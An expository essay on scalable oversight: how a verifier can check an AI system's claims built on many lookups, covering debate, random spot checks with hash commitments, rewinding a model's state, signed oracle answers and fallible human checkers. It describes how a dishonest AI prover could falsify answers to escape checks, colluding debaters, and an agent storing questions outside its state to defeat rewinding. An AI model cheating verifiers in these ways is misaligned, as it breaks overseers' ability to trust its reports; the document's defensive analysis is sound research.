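Any computation can be written as a table, with one row for the contents of the computer's memory at each moment. Each entry depends on only a few entries in the row above. A reader can therefore check the table in small patches, and if every patch is right, the whole computation is right.

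Suppose an AI system reports that a machine is safe because all 1,000 of its parts have passed inspection. It looked up each part in a register and counted the failures. The table begins like this:

| Row | Part | Register's answer, as recorded | Failures so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bolt | Passed | 0 |
| 2 | Valve | Passed | 0 |
| 3 | Pump | Passed | 0 |
| 4 | Hose | Passed | 0 |

To check a row, a reader takes the count from the row above and adds 1 if the part failed. All four rows pass this check. But if the register lists the pump as failed, the table's final count of 0 should be 1, even though every row still follows from the one above it. The reader can find this error only by looking up the pump.

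In 1992 Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani argued that this *local checkability* is a major reason why results such as IP = PSPACE don't relativise. In their formal version, a proof is valid if it passes many very short checks, each with time to read only a few symbols. To consult an oracle, a check must first write out its query, and it has time to write only a very short one, so local checkability fails for some oracles.

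Fortnow objected that this was an unreasonably weak way to consult an oracle. He let the checker mark the start and end of a question already written in the proof, much as a reader clicks on a citation instead of typing it out. He proved that with this change, local checkability holds for every oracle. He thought the algebra was the real reason IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise. As evidence, he showed that the theorem does hold for oracles that also answer the algebraic versions of their questions.

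Fortnow's objection is convincing, but it doesn't reduce the number of lookups the verifier needs. His checker can look up the answer in any one patch, but the proof is valid only if every patch passes, so checking the machine still takes 1,000 lookups. To use fewer, the verifier would need a way to spread the false entry for the pump across the other rows, as the algebra does for errors in ordinary computations.

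### Why a verifier can't skip most lookups

A *succinct argument* is a proof that takes far less work to check than the original computation took, and it only has to resist cheating provers with limited computing power. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no succinct argument for arbitrary computations with an oracle lets the verifier make far fewer lookups than the computation did, even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds.

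The idea behind the proof also applies to the safety register. Suppose that every part passed in one register, and that a second register is identical except that one of the 1,000 parts, chosen at random, failed. An honest prover with the first register can convince the verifier that the machine is safe. A cheating prover with the second can run the honest prover's program as if that part had passed, and so send the same messages. If the verifier looks up 50 parts, there is only a 5% chance that the failed part is among them. Otherwise the verifier sees the same thing in both cases and accepts the false claim too.

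The theorem assumes a random oracle, where each answer is independent of all the others. Real sources have more structure, so a reader can spot some errors by comparing entries, such as when a register dates a pump's inspection to before the factory opened. The theorem also rules out only a method that works for every computation, so methods that make extra assumptions may still be possible.

| Method | Verifier's lookups | Main assumption |
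|---|---|---|
| Debate | Often one, on the disputed answer | One debater is truthful and can find the other's error |
| Spot checks | A number that depends on the share of answers a cheat must falsify | A few false answers can't change the result |
| Rewinding | The same as for spot checks | The same, and the verifier can fully reset the model |
| Signed answers | None | The sources sign their answers |

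### Debate with a truthful opponent

In a debate about the machine, a second AI system can tell the judge that the pump failed, and the judge can check this with one lookup. The 2018 result behind debate shows that two competing debaters can convince a judge with limited time of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same large class that IP = PSPACE covers. This result does relativise, meaning that it holds whatever the oracle.

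The judge may not have to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the debate a judge has to read. In the paper's main method, cross-examination, one debater, Alice, writes down the output of every *gate*, or basic logical operation, in a computation. Her opponent, Bob, gives the position of one gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads the position, the gate's output and its two inputs. For example, if an "and" gate has inputs 1 and 0 but Alice has written 1 as its output, she loses.

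For a computation with about a million gates, the position takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in all. For a billion gates, the total is 33. In general, the total is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of gates, plus three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits.

These figures leave out most of the work, since Alice has to write a million entries and Bob has to search them for an error. If the disputed entry were a lookup, the judge would also have to read the question and consult the source. And if both debaters wanted the machine approved, or shared a false belief about the pump, neither would point to row 3. This is why Chen and colleagues find the assumption of a truthful debater especially worrying.

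A truthful debater can also lose when the error is too hard to find. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, so he knows at least one of the 1,000 claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal a factor, and no published method can find one in a reasonable time for every number of that size, so he may be unable to say which claim is false. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

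In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Bob gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a probability that she says is too high or too low, and they debate that claim further. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

The method also rejects some correct arguments. An argument has to be *stable*: small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Alice's 1,000 ranges fail this test even if the number is prime, because lowering each probability by a tenth of a percentage point could make a factor likely. She would have to find another argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust arguments that depend so precisely on many rough judgements. That seems right for human judgement, but the stability requirement would also exclude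 the safety claim about the machine, which fails if any one of its 1,000 parts does.

Their example of a debate about code has the same structure as the cents error in the refund function. A reviewer says a function returns the wrong value. The coder traces the function and cites a library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge then only has to look up which version the live system runs.

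### Spot checks

Chen and colleagues do without the truthful opponent by restricting the kind of computation. They call a computation *robust* if its result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. To change the result, a cheater has to falsify many answers, and random checks are likely to find at least one of them.

Suppose an AI system surveys 1,000 residents and reports that most of them want a new bridge. If only 400 said yes, the system has to falsify at least 101 answers, just over 10%, to report a majority. If 10% of the answers are false, each randomly checked answer has a 90% chance of being true. The chance that 22 checked answers are all true is 0.9²², or about 10%, so 22 random checks find at least one false answer about 90% of the time.

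The table gives the results for other shares. The checks are random and can land on the same answer twice.

| Share of answers that must be false | Cheats caught by 22 checks | Checks needed to catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.96% | 7 |
| 10% | 90% | 22 |
| 1% | 20% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,302 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false answers, not the total number of answers, so 22 checks would also be enough for a survey of a million people. The last row describes the machine, where one false answer in 1,000 is enough. Random checking doesn't help there, because looking up every part once takes only 1,000 lookups.

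The prover also has to settle on its answers before it knows which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could give true answers wherever the verifier looks and false ones elsewhere. In one of the methods that Chen and colleagues describe, this takes three steps:

1. The prover writes down all its questions and answers and sends a *hash*, a short code calculated from the whole list. Finding a different list with the same hash is too hard for any practical computer.
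2. The prover proves that it knows a list with that hash, and that the computation gives the claimed result if one uses the answers on the list. This step involves no oracle, so the standard methods work.
3. The verifier picks random positions on the list. The prover reveals those entries, and the verifier looks up the answers.

The proof in step 2 covers everything that follows from the recorded answers, and the lookups in step 3 test a sample of those answers. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against cheats with unlimited computing power, but it needs more lookups when later questions depend on earlier answers.

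It is less clear how many real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that the output isn't very meaningful if a few human mistakes can change it. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but doesn't help much against a cheat who can choose which answers to falsify. Suppose five inspectors examine each of the 1,000 parts. To pass the failed pump, a cheat has to falsify three of 5,000 answers. That is 0.06%, down from 0.1% with one inspector per part, so random checks are even less likely to catch the cheat.

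This problem affects one of their own examples, a long legal contract that is acceptable only if every passage is correct. Checking a sample of its clauses provides little assurance, because the sample could miss a single bad clause.

They also have a method that needs only one lookup and no robustness, for oracles whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. It restores the algebra that spreads errors out. Any database can be converted into this form, but a value at a random point generally depends on all of the entries, so someone the verifier trusts would have to calculate it from the whole database.

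### Rewinding the model

Unlike most provers, an AI model has an exact state that its operator can save and restore later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this in place of a hash. After the model works out its answers, the verifier saves its state and asks for one entry, then restores the state and asks for another. The model has no memory of the earlier question, so it can't adjust its answers to fit the pattern of the checks.

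Their guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, and it needs no cryptographic assumptions. Guan and colleagues question whether it is prudent to rely on such assumptions while AI systems are putting them under more scrutiny, and point to recent AI results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The researchers tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many six-pixel views of one image and reported whether it guessed a given digit for most of them. The number of views ranged from 256 (2⁸) to about 67 million (2²⁶), but the verifier's median number of lookups stayed between 74 and 80. The researchers proved that a cheat would succeed less than once in a trillion attempts.

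These figures agree with the formula for spot checks. For the typical image, a cheat would have had to falsify 30–32% of the answers. If 30% are false, the probability that 80 checks all miss them is 0.7⁸⁰, or about 4 in 10 trillion.

The votes were unusually favourable for spot checks. Guan and colleagues used the first 50 images for which the vote picked the right digit and a dishonest prover would have had to falsify at least about an eighth of 256 answers. Checking a close vote would take far more lookups. All the provers in the experiment were honest, so the evidence that cheating would fail comes only from the proof.

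For the largest computations, the prover also does extra work, about 60 times as much as running the computation itself. The verifier saved time only above about seven million lookups, but each lookup in the test took almost no time. If each one required a person or a large model, the verifier would save time with far fewer lookups.

Rewinding fails if the model can store anything outside the saved state. An AI agent that can write to a file or a web page could record the verifier's questions there and read them after being rewound. The verifier must also control the machine that runs the model, which is possible for a company testing its own system but not for a customer using it over the internet.

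### Signed answers

If the sources cooperate, the verifier doesn't need to make any lookups. In Goldwasser and Kalai's *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026), the source attaches a digital signature to each question and answer. The safety register would sign the statement "pump: failed". The AI system can't forge a signature on "pump: passed", so it can't prove that it followed the rules, used signed answers, and found no failures.

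The proof is short, and the verifier doesn't have to inspect 1,000 separate signatures. The computation doesn't need to be robust, since any false answer would lack a valid signature. An AI agent can also update the proof after every step, which suits long tasks and conversations. Security depends on a cryptographic assumption called Learning with Errors, which is roughly that a large set of equations is hard to solve when each contains a small random error.

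Anyone can check such a proof, including an auditor who has no access to the register. Spot checks are harder to make public. Goldwasser and Kalai give a version in which the prover sends a single proof and the verifier holds a secret key that conceals which answers it will check. They also prove that a fixed public procedure can't replace the key if it makes few lookups and uses only a short set of public settings, even for a simple majority vote. A cheating prover who can work out which answers the verifier will look up can report those answers correctly and falsify others.

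A signature establishes only who gave an answer. If an inspector wrongly recorded that the pump had passed, the register's answer will be wrong but still have a valid signature. The signature on an old answer also stays valid after the pump breaks. Goldwasser and Kalai suggest including the database's version in the question, so that the proof shows which version the AI system used. Most web pages don't have signatures for individual facts, so the method is more practical for registers, laboratories and banks that have a reason to start providing them.

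### Checkers who make mistakes

In standard interactive proofs, the verifier performs every check correctly. Zhang and colleagues model a human reviewer who sometimes gets a check wrong. Each check the AI system passes counts as evidence for its claim. The reviewer accepts the claim once there is enough evidence, and rejects it after one failed check or when time runs out.

Adding checks makes the reviewer less likely to accept a false claim, but it also gives the reviewer more chances to wrongly reject a true one. In the earlier example, the conference organiser's schedule has 200 requirements, one of which fails. The organiser would need 460 random checks to have a 90% chance of finding it, so checking each of the 200 once is better. But if the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule would pass all 200 only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰).

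Checking every apparent conflict a second time would help. If the mistakes were independent, both checks would give a false alarm in only one of 10,000 comparisons, and a perfect schedule would pass 98% of the time. But people often misread the same thing twice, so the real pass rate would probably be lower.

Zhang and colleagues also work out when several small checks are better than one large one. The reviewer has limited effort, so splitting the work leaves less for each check. The small checks must be sufficiently easier than the large one to make up for this, and each must have a known chance of exposing a false claim.

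Their example is a claim that two grids of numbers, multiplied as matrices, give a third. The whole multiplication is long and error-prone, so the reviewer can instead multiply both sides by a random column of 0s and 1s. This takes much less arithmetic and exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, five of these checks miss a wrong answer at most once in 32 times.

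Zhang and colleagues calculate that five small checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while doing the full multiplication with the same effort doesn't. However, they assumed how demanding each check would be and didn't measure it. Their tests used a second language model as the reviewer, so the tests provide no evidence about how often people make mistakes.

Splitting an argument into small steps has worked less well with real people. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. A step in a verbal argument is harder to judge than an entry in a schedule, and nobody knows in advance how likely a judge is to catch a bad step.

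### How well do these models fit real justifications?

The theory applies best to a fixed procedure with a definite list of questions, such as the check of the 1,000 parts. An AI agent's log of its searches and results fits fairly well. A legal argument or a medical recommendation fits less well, because someone first has to decide which claims it makes and what each one depends on. The proof also can't reveal that the procedure left out a necessary question, such as whether the patient's kidneys are failing.

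These models also define the correct result as whatever follows from the oracle's actual answers, so if the drug label is wrong, the wrong dose counts as correct. An oracle gives the same answer every time, but people don't. Suppose two honest experts disagree on 20% of questions, and a verifier asks one of them to check 22 answers from the other. All 22 will match less than 1% of the time, so a verifier who rejects any mismatch will reject almost every honest prover. Allowing a few mismatches would fix this but let a dishonest prover get away with some false answers.

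The theory assumes a prover that puts false answers wherever they help it most. An AI system that makes honest mistakes may be easier to check, particularly if the mistakes are common. If a system invents 10% of its citations, a lawyer who looks up 22 picked at random from its past work will probably find a fake. But if only one of the 40 cases cited in a brief is invented, looking up 22 of them at random finds it only 55% of the time. Looking up the other 18 as well would take about nine minutes.
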